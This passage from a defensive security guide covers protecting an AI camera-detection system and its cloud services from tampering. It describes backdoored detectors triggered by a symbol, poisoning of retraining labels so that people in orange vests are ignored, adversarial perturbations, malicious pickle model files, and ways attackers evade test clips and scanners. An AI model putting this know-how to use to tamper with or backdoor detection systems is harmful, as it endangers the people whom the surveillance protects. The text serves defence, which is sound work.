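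In Uptane, each unit also signs a report of the version it has installed. Uptane's *Best Practices* recommends giving every unit a different key and storing the matching public keys in the Director's database. The reports help an owner find vehicles that missed an update. They are weaker than attestation if the unit's own software writes the report and can use the key, because malicious software could report the expected version.

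### What a valid signature leaves out

The US company SolarWinds makes Orion, software for managing computer networks. In 2020, intruders on its build machine added a backdoor to Orion by replacing a source file while the machine was compiling the software. SolarWinds signed the result and released it as an ordinary update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders then broke into a much smaller number of them, including several US government agencies.

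A two-of-three signing rule wouldn't have helped, because all three signers would have approved what looked like their own company's release. Secure boot and attestation would also have accepted the file, because its signature correctly identified who released it.

A reproducible build might well have exposed the change, since the intruders altered the program during the build and a clean machine would have produced a different file. It wouldn't have exposed a dishonest programmer who put the same code into the source. To catch that, the maker needs a second person to review every change, and the yard can only ask whether the maker does this.

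Testing by customers offers limited protection against malicious updates. The malicious code in Orion stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, long enough to pass a short trial. A longer trial would have caught it only if someone had been watching for unfamiliar network connections. Attackers could also make later malware wait longer.

### Waiting against patching

The yard should keep installing updates even after SolarWinds. Intruders can learn from a published fix roughly where the flaw is, which makes cameras still running the old version easier targets.

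The yard can estimate how long to wait. Suppose that 1 release in 200 is harmful, either by accident or because someone tampered with it, and that a two-week trial catches 80% of those. The trial then avoids a 0.4% risk. It also leaves the other cameras unpatched for 14 days. If $a$ is the chance per year that someone exploits the flaw, and either outcome would do equal harm, waiting is worthwhile when

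$$a\times\frac{14}{365}<0.004,\qquad\text{that is, } a<10\%.$$

For a minor flaw with a 2% yearly chance of exploitation, a two-week trial adds only a 0.08% risk and is clearly worth it. If criminals are already using the flaw and the yearly chance is 60%, two weeks adds a 2.3% risk. The yard should then test for one night, which adds less than 0.2% but still reveals firmware that crashes or detects nobody. Never updating is the worst choice in either case. Even with a 10% yearly chance of exploitation, never updating carries 20 times the risk of installing one release untested.

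These percentages are guesses, and the 80% is probably optimistic for deliberate tampering. The comparison still shows that the right delay depends on the flaw. Where possible, staff can reduce the risk of waiting by letting the affected cameras connect only to the recorder and the update server.

### Ten cameras before the other 190

If staff choose the ten trial cameras at random, they may miss a fault that affects only some hardware. For example, if the fault affects only ten of the 200 cameras, because they contain a different sensor, a random trial would include none of them 59% of the time. Staff should choose at least one camera of each hardware version, with a mixture of lamp-lit and dark views. The gate camera should join the trial only if another camera covers the gate.

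Before installing anything, staff save each trial camera's settings, model hash and recent detection records. They leave the other 190 cameras unchanged as a comparison group, then check the following.

| What to compare | Reason to stop |
|---|---|
| Attestation report against the maker's published values | Any mismatch |
| Settings, labels and watched areas before and after | A change that nobody approved |
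| Camera's detections against those of the old model, run on the same video at the recorder | People whom only the old model finds |
| Staged walks at night against earlier results | Clearly more misses |
| Nightly alerts on the ten against alerts on the 190 | A rise or fall on the ten alone |
| Network connections before and after | A destination the maker can't explain |

The comparison group keeps testers from mistaking the effects of the weather for those of the new version. If alerts fall from 4.0 to 3.0 a night on the trial cameras and from 4.1 to 3.1 on the others, fewer people probably came past. If alerts fall on the trial cameras but stay at 4.1 on the others, the new version may be missing people.

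Staff need to stage many walks. Suppose earlier tests have established that the cameras detect 95% of walkers. In 200 walks, 20 for each camera, staff should expect about 190 detections, typically give or take 3. A version that detected only 90% would produce around 180, which would stand out. On a single camera, the same drop means 18 detections instead of 19, which could easily be chance. Even if the cameras detected all 200 walkers, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%. Ordinary walks would also not reveal a backdoor triggered by a symbol on a bag.

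Before the trial, staff should write down which results would make them stop, so that nobody explains away a bad result to finish on time. If the ten cameras pass, the other 190 can follow in groups of about 50. Neighbouring cameras should be in different groups because each camera can't record while it restarts. The yard has only one recorder, so staff can't try its updates on a few devices first. They need a spare recorder, or at least a tested way to restore the old software.

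### What the rules require at the end of 2026

Several laws and standards cover parts of this procedure, but most don't yet bind manufacturers of cameras that are already installed.

| Rule | Scope and status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold in the EU; reporting since 11 September 2026, main requirements from 11 December 2027 | Protected software and settings, securely distributed updates, reports of attacks |
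| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and resistance to tampering, including altered inputs and poisoned models |
| UN Regulation 156 | Road vehicles; in the EU, all new vehicles since July 2024 | An approved update process, protection against false updates, and safe recovery when an update over the air fails |
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Consumer devices; a voluntary European standard | Verification of updates received over a network; secure boot as a recommendation |
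| NIST SP 800-193 | Computer firmware; voluntary US guidance from 2018 | Protection of firmware, detection of unauthorised changes, and recovery |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since September, a manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Severe security incidents have the same early deadlines, but the final report is due within a month.

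The Act's text on EUR-Lex gives malicious code in a maker's update channel as an example of a severe incident, so a camera maker in SolarWinds' position would have to report it. Makers don't have to report a flaw that well-meaning researchers find and nobody has exploited. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the reporting period starts once the maker is reasonably certain after an initial assessment. A slow investigation could therefore delay the warning, although the maker must assess the matter as soon as possible.

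The 24-hour limit applies to makers' reports to the authorities. Makers must also inform their users, but the yard should put its own deadline and contact address in the contract. Jones, an adviser at a security company, overstates what the yard can expect in the opinion piece *Cyber resilience reporting*, which says suppliers now have 24 hours to tell their customers. Jones is right that a warning may arrive before the fix, and that it is useless to an owner who doesn't know which devices run the affected version.

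The reporting duty also covers products sold years ago. In Help Net Security's *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn’t stop for weekends* (2026), Aurimas Bakas, head of the compliance company Copla, worries most about firmware that a customer installed in 2021 and never updated. He advises makers to keep a register of every version still in use. The yard can help by telling the maker which versions it runs, and should keep a similar register of its own model versions.

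From December 2027, makers must protect "programs and configuration" against changes the user hasn't authorised, which appears to cover a camera's threshold and label list as well as its firmware. Makers must normally fix flaws for at least five years and keep each security update available for at least ten years. Where technically feasible, they must separate security updates from new features, which would let the yard install an urgent fix without also accepting a new detector. Automatic security updates will be the default where applicable, but users can postpone them or opt out, so the ten-camera trial will still be possible.

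Cameras sold before that date are exempt from these requirements unless someone substantially modifies them, so if the yard buys new cameras in 2027, it should require the same protections by contract. Makers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It isn't certain how strictly commercial cameras will be assessed. The Act classes smart-home security cameras as "important" products, and Jones says that whether commercial systems belong in that class too is a question for the supplier. Makers of important products can assess them themselves only if they apply recognised standards or certification schemes. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance* reports that the standards weren't yet available when the reporting duties began. Without them, an independent body must do the assessment.

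According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, the Act exempts motor vehicles and medical devices, so it covers neither a self-driving car nor a hospital's CT scanner. A cloud service counts as part of the product only if the maker is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. If the yard rents its cloud model from a different company, the camera's conformity mark doesn't cover that model.

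#### The AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is more specific about attacks on models, but it applies only to high-risk systems and its dates have moved. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 set fixed dates. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the original date for Annex III as 2 August 2026, so the delay for those uses is 16 months.

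A detector that reports only that somebody is in the yard probably isn't on the Annex III list, but face recognition that identifies people at the gate could be. The yard should take legal advice before switching it on. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly. If a supplier replaces the detection model with a very different one after that date, the change might bring an old system under the Act, so the yard should ask whether it does before accepting the update.

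A high-risk system is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that article demands. The supplier must still satisfy Article 15's separate requirements for accuracy and robustness, so a camera with properly signed updates could fail to comply because its detector misses too many people.

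## Protecting the cloud side: video accounts, model stores and inference servers

Signed updates control which software a camera runs, but someone with the right login to the yard's cloud service can suppress alerts from all 200 cameras without installing anything. The damage they can do depends on whether the login allows changes or only viewing.

| What the intruder reaches | If they can only look | If they can also make changes | How long a change lasts |
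|---|---|---|---|
| Stored clips | Learn when guards make their rounds | Delete or replace the clip of a theft | Permanently, unless the recorder still has the original |
| Settings of every camera | Learn the thresholds and unwatched areas | Darken pictures or raise thresholds | Until someone restores the old values; a restart doesn't help |
| Cloud model's file | Copy the model and practise on it | Install a model that ignores chosen people | Until the provider loads a clean file |
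| Server that runs the model | See each clip as it arrives | Return false scores | Until a restart, or longer if they also changed files |
| Data for retraining | See the pictures and their labels | Teach the next model to ignore something | From the next retraining until someone cleans the data and trains again |
| Update server | Learn which cameras run old versions | Withhold updates; install false firmware if cameras don't check signatures | Until the cameras get the right version, and possibly longer |

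An intruder who can view but not change cloud data may still gain what they need to alter pictures later. For example, copying the cloud model would give them the knowledge of the classifier that made Wang and colleagues' attackers much more successful.

Changes to the retraining data are the slowest to take effect and the hardest to undo. Suppose guards mark each alert as true or false, and the provider trains the next model on those marks. If an intruder marks 300 clips of people in orange vests as false alarms, the current model stays the same, but the next one may learn to ignore people in orange vests. Changing passwords won't fix that model. The provider needs dated copies of the training data so that it can go back to a clean one.

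### The Verkada breach of 2021

Verkada, a US company, sells cameras that customers manage through its cloud platform. In March 2021, an intruder broke in through a server that support staff used to change settings on many cameras at once, for instance to correct underexposed video. According to Verkada's *Summary* of the incident, the server was exposed to the internet and held administrator credentials. With these, the intruder could get into a support website and reach customers' cameras from there.

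The Verkada breach is known mainly as a loss of privacy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) alleges that the intruder could reach over 150,000 live cameras and watched psychiatric patients and prisoners. Verkada says the intruder may have received pictures from at most 4,530 cameras. The figures are compatible because the complaint's figure includes every camera the intruder could reach.

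The same access also threatened the integrity of the cameras and their video. A tool that brightens the images from a batch of cameras could presumably also darken them, making them useless to any model that depends on them. The intruder also ran commands on 25 cameras at six organisations, though Verkada describes the commands as basic reconnaissance. Verkada's platform also sends cameras their configuration and firmware, but it isn't clear whether this intruder could have sent false firmware.

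Verkada found no evidence that anyone had altered or deleted video stored on the cameras. It compared the firmware and system files of every device with the expected hashes, before and after a restart. This is good evidence that the intruder left no altered software behind, but weaker evidence about settings, which have no single expected hash because customers can legitimately change them. The start of the intrusion is also uncertain. Verkada (2021) first told customers that the attackers had probably entered the server on 7 March, while the later report dates the attack to 8 and 9 March. The earlier date is the safer starting point for a customer reviewing old settings changes.

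An earlier intrusion, in December 2020, is more worrying for firmware because someone broke into an old Verkada server for building it. An employee had failed to restore the server's security settings, and the intruder used it to attack other internet addresses. According to the complaint, the company learned of the intrusion only when Amazon's cloud service flagged the activity more than two weeks later, and Verkada's logs were too poor to show whether the intruder had read or copied data from the server. The complaint doesn't allege that anyone altered firmware. If someone had, comparing the cameras' firmware with the official hashes might not have revealed the change, because Verkada might have calculated those hashes from the altered build.

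The internet company Cloudflare used Verkada cameras in five offices, and its own network monitoring showed exactly which connections they had made, according to Graham-Cumming (2021) in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack*. The article's timeline puts the first unauthorised access at 14:51 UTC on 8 March, about 27 hours before Verkada learned of the breach. The intruder had told journalists, which a thief wouldn't do, and that is why Verkada found out when it did.

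The goods yard could keep similar records. A camera that suddenly contacts an unfamiliar website would stand out in a network log, but an order to raise a threshold would look like ordinary traffic because it would arrive over the camera's usual encrypted connection to the cloud.

#### What the settlement requires

In August 2024, the US government sued Verkada after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency. Verkada settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC, the $2.95 million penalty was for unwanted marketing emails, but the settlement also requires the company to meet security obligations for 20 years.

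The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, requires Verkada to log and monitor activity, limit each employee's access to what their job requires, and watch for unexpected changes to files. Staff must log in with a second factor that resists phishing, which rules out codes sent by text message. An independent assessor must review the security programme every two years.

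The order covers integrity as well as secrecy and mentions unauthorised alteration. Verkada has also obtained several security certifications since the breach. However, the information the order protects includes live footage and video archives but not detection thresholds or models. A buyer still needs to ask any camera supplier which of its employees can change a customer's thresholds, and to limit that access in the contract.

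### Wyze customers who saw other people's pictures

A cloud service can mix up customers' data without any intruder. On 16 February 2024, an outage at Amazon's cloud service disconnected cameras made by Wyze, whose on-camera detector HiddenLayer later studied. When the cameras reconnected all at once, they overloaded a newly added caching library, which stores recent results for reuse. Wyze's *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) explains that the library then mixed up device and user IDs.

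About 13,000 people received preview pictures from other people's cameras, and 1,504 tapped on them. In a few cases, this opened a recorded video. Live video was unaffected, and the fault involved just under 0.25% of users, according to Wyze (2024).

Wyze reported that people saw the wrong pictures, but not that anyone changed a stranger's camera. If a service used the same faulty record to decide who may change a camera's settings, strangers could change them too.

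Showing the wrong video can also cause harm by itself. If the yard's cloud service labelled a clip from camera 12 as coming from camera 90, the guard would run to the wrong fence. Signing each camera's video with its own key would prevent this, because a clip from camera 12 would fail a check against camera 90's public key. Wyze removed the library, added another check before showing recorded videos, and stopped relying on cached data to decide which user owns which camera.

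### Flaws in the server that runs the model

An *inference server* is a program that keeps trained models loaded, receives inputs and returns the models' outputs. If the yard's provider uses NVIDIA's popular Triton server, an intruder who takes it over could give every clip from the gate a score of 0.1 without altering the model file, the threshold or the stored video.

In 2025, the security company Wiz found a chain of flaws that could let someone without a login take control of a Triton server. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* lists stolen models, stolen data and altered model responses among the possible consequences. Wiz didn't report altering a model's responses in a test, but full control of the server would make that possible. NVIDIA released a fix on 4 August, 81 days after Wiz reported the problem. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) records no known exploitation as of two days after the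 fix, which is too early to be very reassuring.

A provider that installed this fix and then stopped updating would have been vulnerable again within a year. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) describes a way to bypass Triton's login check in every version before r26.03, and the possible effects include data tampering. Croatia's national computer emergency team, CERT.hr, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-24207* (2026). Another login flaw followed in July, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47481* (2026) rates 6.5.

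heise online's *AI Tools* reports five more Triton flaws, as well as problems in DALI, NVIDIA's software for preparing images and video for models. An intruder in DALI could presumably alter a picture after every signature check and just before the model receives it. The article adds that it was unclear how administrators could recognise machines that someone had already attacked. The yard should therefore ask how quickly its provider installs such fixes. It should also ask whether only the provider's own intake program can send requests to the inference server, since a stranger can't easily exploit a server they can't reach.

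Attackers can also target model stores. After a breach in July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts models for many developers, found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but its assessment was still under way when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Dubach (2026) points out that finding no unauthorised change in released software doesn't prove that the intruders lacked the access to make one.

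### Model files that attack the server

Some model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Files in pickle, a common Python format, can run code while a server loads them, so an attacker could use a doctored model to take over the server. Formats such as SafeTensors prevent this by storing only the numbers.

Most scanners search a model file for forbidden functions without running it. Attackers can evade them by choosing a less familiar function with the same effect, or by packing the file in a way the scanner can't open. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) instead load and run the model on a test machine and watch its behaviour.

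The ModelShield program records *system calls*, a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Loading an ordinary model produces thousands of these, mostly from the surrounding software. ModelShield tags the calls that begin with the model and follows the tag through any other programs the model starts. It then compares the sequence with 195 attack patterns. It raises an alarm if tagged calls read a file of passwords and then send a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if they only read the file, because harmless software sometimes reads sensitive files.

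Ali and Case compared ModelShield with other tools on a published collection of files.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, of 84 | Harmless files flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Searches the file | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Searches the file | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Searches the file | 82 | 91 |

ModelShield's 47 is low partly because 23 of the 37 files it missed ran without doing anything it classifies as harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. Another five needed missing software, and ModelShield caught all five once the researchers installed that software. It was also the only tool to catch all 29 published tricks for evading scanners.

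ModelShield scanned 145,000 models from three public sites and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One gave its creator remote control of any machine that loaded it, and people had downloaded it 108 times in three days. ModelAudit caught 38 of the 41. But in a sample of 10,000 models, the file-searching tools together flagged 565, only eight of which were malicious. ModelShield caught five of those eight. Ali and Case recommend using both methods.

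The zero in the last column of the table is encouraging, but a tool that wrongly flags about 1% of harmless files could also flag none in a sample of 252. That error rate would be a nuisance for a site that checks 100,000 models but not for the yard's provider, which may accept only a few models a year. ModelShield typically takes 12.3 seconds per model, so speed isn't a problem either.

Ali and Case assume that the intruder doesn't already control the machine running ModelShield. An intruder who had taken over the inference server might be able to switch off the monitoring or falsify its records, so the provider should screen models on a separate machine before they reach the server.

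ModelShield also checks for attacks on the computer, not for wrong answers. It would pass a backdoored detector that ignores anyone carrying a certain bag, because that detector only multiplies and adds numbers, as a normal model does. Four of the test files it missed wrote to places it doesn't treat as sensitive, so a malicious model that edited the yard's threshold file might also go undetected.

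### Protecting the yard's cloud service

#### Separate accounts for viewing and for changing

The yard should secure its accounts first, because the largest risk in its ranking was someone raising the threshold with one stolen password. A guard's account should allow viewing clips and answering alerts, but not changing settings. Two supervisors can each have a separate account for changing settings, protected by a second login factor, and the service can require both supervisors to approve a new threshold. The recorder needs an account that can only upload clips, so that someone who steals its password can't delete earlier ones.

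These measures don't cover the provider's support staff. If getting into a support account has a feasibility of 0.1, and the success rate and impact stay at 0.9 and 1.0, the risk on the ranking's ten-point scale is $10\times0.1\times0.9\times1.0=0.9$. That equals the risk from the yard's own account after it adds a second login factor, and the yard can't lower it by changing its own passwords. It can ask the provider to keep support access off until a supervisor opens it. If support staff need two hours a month, the account is open only 0.3% of the time. An intruder who controls the provider's servers could still get around this.

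Cameras that accept only settings signed with the yard's own key offer some protection even then, because the cloud service can't sign a new threshold. The cloud model's threshold needs a different solution, because the provider applies it. The service could send every score to the recorder, which would compare it with 0.6 and alert the guard. An intruder would then have to falsify the scores, which requires control of the model or its server, not just a settings page.

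#### Signed models, checked when they load

The inference server should check a model file's signature each time it loads the file, before running any part of it. It should first copy the file to a location that no one else can write to, then check and load that copy. Otherwise an intruder could swap the file between the check and the load.

The signing key shouldn't be available to the people or programs that manage the model store. If one login can both replace a model and sign the replacement, the signature adds little protection. The yard's provider should screen and test each new model, have a second person sign it, and only then put it in the store. A signature won't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when it was signed, or changes to the model in memory after it loads.

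#### Change logs that administrators can't edit

An intruder with administrator rights can raise the threshold for a few hours, lower it again and delete both entries from the log. To preserve the record, the service should immediately copy each entry to a separate account where administrators can't edit or delete anything. Each entry should include the old and new values, the time and the account that made the change.

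The service can also link the entries with hashes. If $e_i$ is the $i$-th entry and $H$ the hash function, it calculates

$$h_i=H(h_{i-1},\,e_i).$$

Altering entry 40 changes $h_{40}$ and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the yard should save the latest hash on its own computer every night. Rewriting the previous days' entries would then cause a mismatch with the saved hash.

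The log limits how long a false setting lasts only if someone reads the log. With a monthly review, a raised threshold would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. If the log account texts both supervisors whenever a threshold changes, they could restore the old value the same night. An intruder who changes the setting directly in the provider's database may leave no log entry, so the recorder should also fetch the current settings regularly and compare them with the approved ones.

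#### Isolation between customers

The yard shares its provider with other companies, so a flaw in the separation between customers can expose its video even if its own accounts are well secured. In July 2021, four months after the breach, an outside assessor found that a faulty permission check in Verkada's platform let attackers retrieve other organisations' video, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The provider should check on every request that the camera or clip belongs to the account making the request. Encrypting each customer's clips with a different key adds protection, because a clip sent to the wrong customer would be unreadable unless the same error also supplied the right key.

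A shared model can carry an attack from one customer to another even if their accounts and clips are separate. If the provider retrains one detector on feedback from all its customers, an intruder with another company's password could train it to ignore people in orange vests, and the yard's cameras would miss them too. The yard can ask the provider to leave other customers' feedback out of the yard's model, but that model may be less accurate because it has fewer examples to learn from. If the yard prefers the shared model, it should be able to keep the old version until the new one has passed a test on the yard's own clips.

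## Detecting altered pictures or models, testing the defences, and responding

Test clips can also reveal tampering that signatures and attestation miss, such as firmware that alters pictures before signing them or a change to the model in memory. To find such tampering, staff have to check whether the chain's outputs are correct and whether its pictures agree with other evidence.

### Checking the answers

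#### Known test pictures

Staff can test the chain by sending through a clip whose correct result they already know. Suppose a stored clip of someone climbing the gate scored 0.91 when the provider installed the cloud model. If the same clip now scores 0.35, or still scores 0.91 but no alert reaches the guard, something has changed between the upload and the guard's phone. The test should include the alert, because checking only the model's score would miss a raised alert threshold. A legitimate new model also changes the scores, so staff need a list of expected scores for each approved version.

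Malicious software can defeat this check by recognising the test. If the recorder uploads the same file every morning at six, the software can give that file its usual score and falsify the scores for other files. Staff should choose from several hundred clips, send them at random times, and keep the list of tests on a computer that neither the recorder nor the cloud service can read. An hourly test will find a permanent change within the hour, but it has well under a 1% chance of coinciding with a ten-second attack. Tests with ordinary clips will also miss a backdoor, because the clips don't contain its trigger.

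Uploaded clips don't test the camera. For that, someone still has to walk past the lens.

#### A second path

A second machine can analyse the same frames and compare its results with the first machine's. If both run the same model, their scores should be almost identical, so even a small difference is worth investigating. The comparison can reveal a replaced model or a server that returns false scores. It doesn't reveal an adversarial perturbation, because both copies of the model make the same mistake.

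A perturbation computed for one model might not work on a second, but the two models would also disagree when nobody has interfered. If each model detects 95% of people and their misses are independent, they disagree on $2\times0.95\times0.05=9.5\%$ of people. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for a guard to watch the clip, but weak evidence of tampering.

The two paths must also separate before the point where the intruder gets in. Two models that both receive video from a hacked recorder will produce matching results from the same false picture.

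#### Other sensors and earlier frames

A contact switch on the gate can provide a check on the camera. If the switch records that the gate opened at 02:14 and the camera detected nobody, one of them is wrong. An intruder could defeat this check by falsifying both records, so the switch should report over a separate connection and use a different login.

Software can also compare each frame with earlier ones to look for signs of tampering, such as a person vanishing in the middle of a yard or an exact repeat of earlier footage, which a live camera practically never produces. An intruder can hide an exact repeat by re-encoding the old video, which slightly changes its pixels. Checking for the wrong weather or light is not fully reliable either. Nagothu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge*, built a replay system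 that updated its stored recording as the light and the objects in the room changed.

### Checking the pictures themselves

#### The sensor's noise fingerprint

No two image sensors respond to light in exactly the same way. Some pixels always record slightly more light than their neighbours, which leaves a faint, fixed pattern in every picture. A program can learn this pattern from many pictures taken by the same camera and look for it in a new one. This could expose video from a different camera or a picture made by a generative model.

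A fingerprint check can't expose old footage from the same camera, because that footage has the right fingerprint, as *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (Nagothu, Schwell and colleagues, 2019) points out. The check would probably also miss the attack that erased pedestrians from traffic video, since that attack filled each gap with the same part of an earlier frame from the same camera.

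Fingerprint tools made for photographs may not work on hospital scans. Mirsky and colleagues tried one on scans they had altered with CT-GAN, and it didn't work without modification. They attribute this to the Radon transform, a mathematical step used in producing CT images, which changes the noise pattern. Tools that detect traces of compression aren't much use either, because hospitals usually don't compress scans.

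A digital watermark, a hidden signal that editing damages, can also reveal altered pictures. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical devices that used one, possibly because the added signal could interfere with a diagnosis. In a camera, hostile firmware can defeat a watermark, as it can a signature, by swapping the frames before the watermark is added.

#### Mains flicker

Lamps on a 50 Hz electricity supply flicker about 100 times a second. The supply's frequency drifts slightly as demand changes, and the drift is the same across the whole grid. A camera can record this drift through faint bands in the picture or hum in the sound. If last night's recording is replayed tonight, its drift shouldn't match a record of tonight's supply.

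Nagothu, Chen and colleagues proposed using the hum to detect replayed surveillance footage as it arrives. They preferred to extract it from audio because video takes more computation and needs a powered light source.

Finding flicker in a video doesn't show that the video is real. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI*, examined 600 clips from six video generators and found flicker about as strong as in real footage. The chance that a random real clip has stronger flicker than a random generated one, known as the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

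Comparing the drift with an independent record of the grid worked much better. For sound recordings with a usable trace, the AUC for checking a claimed recording time was 1.0. However, only 38% of recordings had a usable trace, and the AUC over all 40 was 0.774. A separate consistency check wrongly flagged none of 91 genuine recordings. With that sample size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, or about six false alarms a night if the yard checked each of its 200 cameras once a night.

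The yard's cameras also record too slowly for the video version of this method. They run at 15 frames a second, and Wyton and Rehman report that below about 20 the flicker appears at a false frequency. Staff could raise the frame rate at the gate, but the check would still need mains-powered lamps in view, so a missing trace is not evidence of tampering.

An intruder who edits live video doesn't have to imitate the drift, because the rest of the picture already contains it. Wyton and Rehman acknowledge this problem for face-swapped videos. They added detectors for altered content, but on a test that included real face swaps, the combined system was right only 52% of the time and wrongly flagged 37% of the genuine clips. They also exclude attackers who splice in a genuine trace from the right grid and time.

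Some methods don't need a grid record. Lin and Zang (2025), in *Integrating 1D-CNN and Bi-GRU for ENF-Based Video Tampering Detection*, trained a neural network to find breaks in the flicker where someone has removed, repeated or inserted frames. It was right for 93.75% of one-minute clips (91.3% for deletions, 94.6% for duplications and 95.4% for insertions). That error rate would be a serious problem in the yard, where almost no clips would be altered, compared with half of those in each dataset.

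### False alarms at 259 million frames a day

The yard records 288,000 one-minute clips a day (200 cameras for 1,440 minutes each). If Lin and Zang's program wrongly flagged 6.25% of genuine clips, it would raise 18,000 false alarms a day. If an intruder altered ten of one day's clips, the program would probably catch nine, but staff would have to find those nine among the 18,000 false alarms.

A much better detector could still overwhelm the guards if it judged every frame. The yard produces

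$$200\times15\times86{,}400=259{,}200{,}000$$

frames a day. A detector that is wrong once in 100,000 genuine frames would flag 2,592 of them, or one every 33 seconds.

Raising an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, the chance of two in a row would be one in ten billion, and the yard would get a false alarm about once every 39 days. The actual rate would be higher because an error in one frame makes an error in the next much more likely. Neighbouring frames show the same rain and the same moth on the lens, and the encoder builds most frames on earlier ones.

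The table compares independent errors with errors that have a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The detector is wrong on 2,592 frames a day in both cases, but in the second case those frames form about 259 runs averaging ten frames each.

| Flagged frames required in a row | False alarms per day if errors are independent | False alarms per day if errors tend to continue |
|---|---|---|
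| 1 | 2,592 | 259 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 233 |
| 3 | Less than one in 10,000 years | 210 |
| 15 (one second) | Practically none | 59 |
| 45 (three seconds) | Practically none | 2.5 |

Requiring a longer run also makes real attacks easier to miss. Suppose the detector flags 95% of altered frames, independently of each other. It would produce an unbroken run of 45 flags in only about 55% of ten-second attacks. A rule that requires 40 flags in any 45 frames would catch nearly all of them, but would raise somewhat more false alarms.

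Even 2.5 false alarms a day add up to about 900 a year, so if the yard suffers one real attack a year, only about one alarm in 900 is real. A second check with different weaknesses helps much more than checking a few more frames. If the gate switch or a guard walking past dismissed 99% of the false alarms, about nine a year would remain. A second camera would help less because the same rain would affect it.

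Hashes and signatures don't have this problem. A mismatch means the file has changed, though the cause may be an unrecorded update. Staff should use these exact checks wherever they can, and save the statistical ones for changes a hash can't reveal.

### Making the model harder to fool

In *adversarial training*, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for the right answer and $L$ for the size of the model's error, they look for

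$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\,L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the most harmful permitted change $\delta$ for each picture, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. This is expensive, because the developers have to compute an attack before they can learn from it. With a ten-step attack, training takes roughly ten times as much computation.

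Elytra, the patching method by Neddo and colleagues, instead leaves the existing model unchanged and trains a small add-on. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights $W$. The add-on changes this to $W+AB$, where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller tables. If a layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ contains 589,824 numbers. If $A$ has 16 columns and $B$ has 16 rows, together they contain 24,576, about 4% as many. Neddo and colleagues report that Elytra trained 99.7% fewer numbers than comparable retraining and was up to 15 times faster.

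The tests used models that classify cropped pictures of traffic signs, and the results below are for one of them, Google's ViT. AutoAttack combines several strong attacks, and the "square" attack pastes a disruptive square onto the picture.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Under the square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.74% | 73.65% | 89.14% |
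| Add-on trained against AutoAttack | 98.99% | 97.92% | 93.57% |
| Add-on trained against the square | 98.98% | 75.38% | 98.45% |
| Five add-ons, trained separately and merged | 59.30% | 53.97% | 52.31% |
| Five add-ons, trained one after another | 99.42% | 98.37% | 98.70% |

The paper's summary gives an improvement of "up to 24.09%". This figure is in percentage points and equals the accuracy the original model lost under AutoAttack (97.74 minus 73.65). But the best single add-on gained 24.27 points, a relative improvement of about 33%.

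An add-on trained against one attack may do little against another, as the 75.38% figure shows. Merging separately trained add-ons can also ruin the model, even on ordinary pictures. A supplier who offers several add-ons should therefore train each one on top of the last and test the final combination.

These results probably overstate the protection against a determined attacker, because Neddo and colleagues trained the add-ons on perturbations computed for the original model. An intruder who gets the patched model can compute new perturbations for it, and the reported accuracy may not hold against the new perturbations.

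Neither method helps if the intruder replaces the picture. If the gate camera's model receives last night's footage, "nobody" is the correct answer for what it was shown, and a more robust model will give that answer more reliably. If the intruder replaces the model, the protection is lost with the old weights. Each add-on is also another file to protect, because Neddo and colleagues warn that the same technique could efficiently insert a backdoor. The maker should sign each add-on and include it in the manifest with its model.

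### Testing the defences

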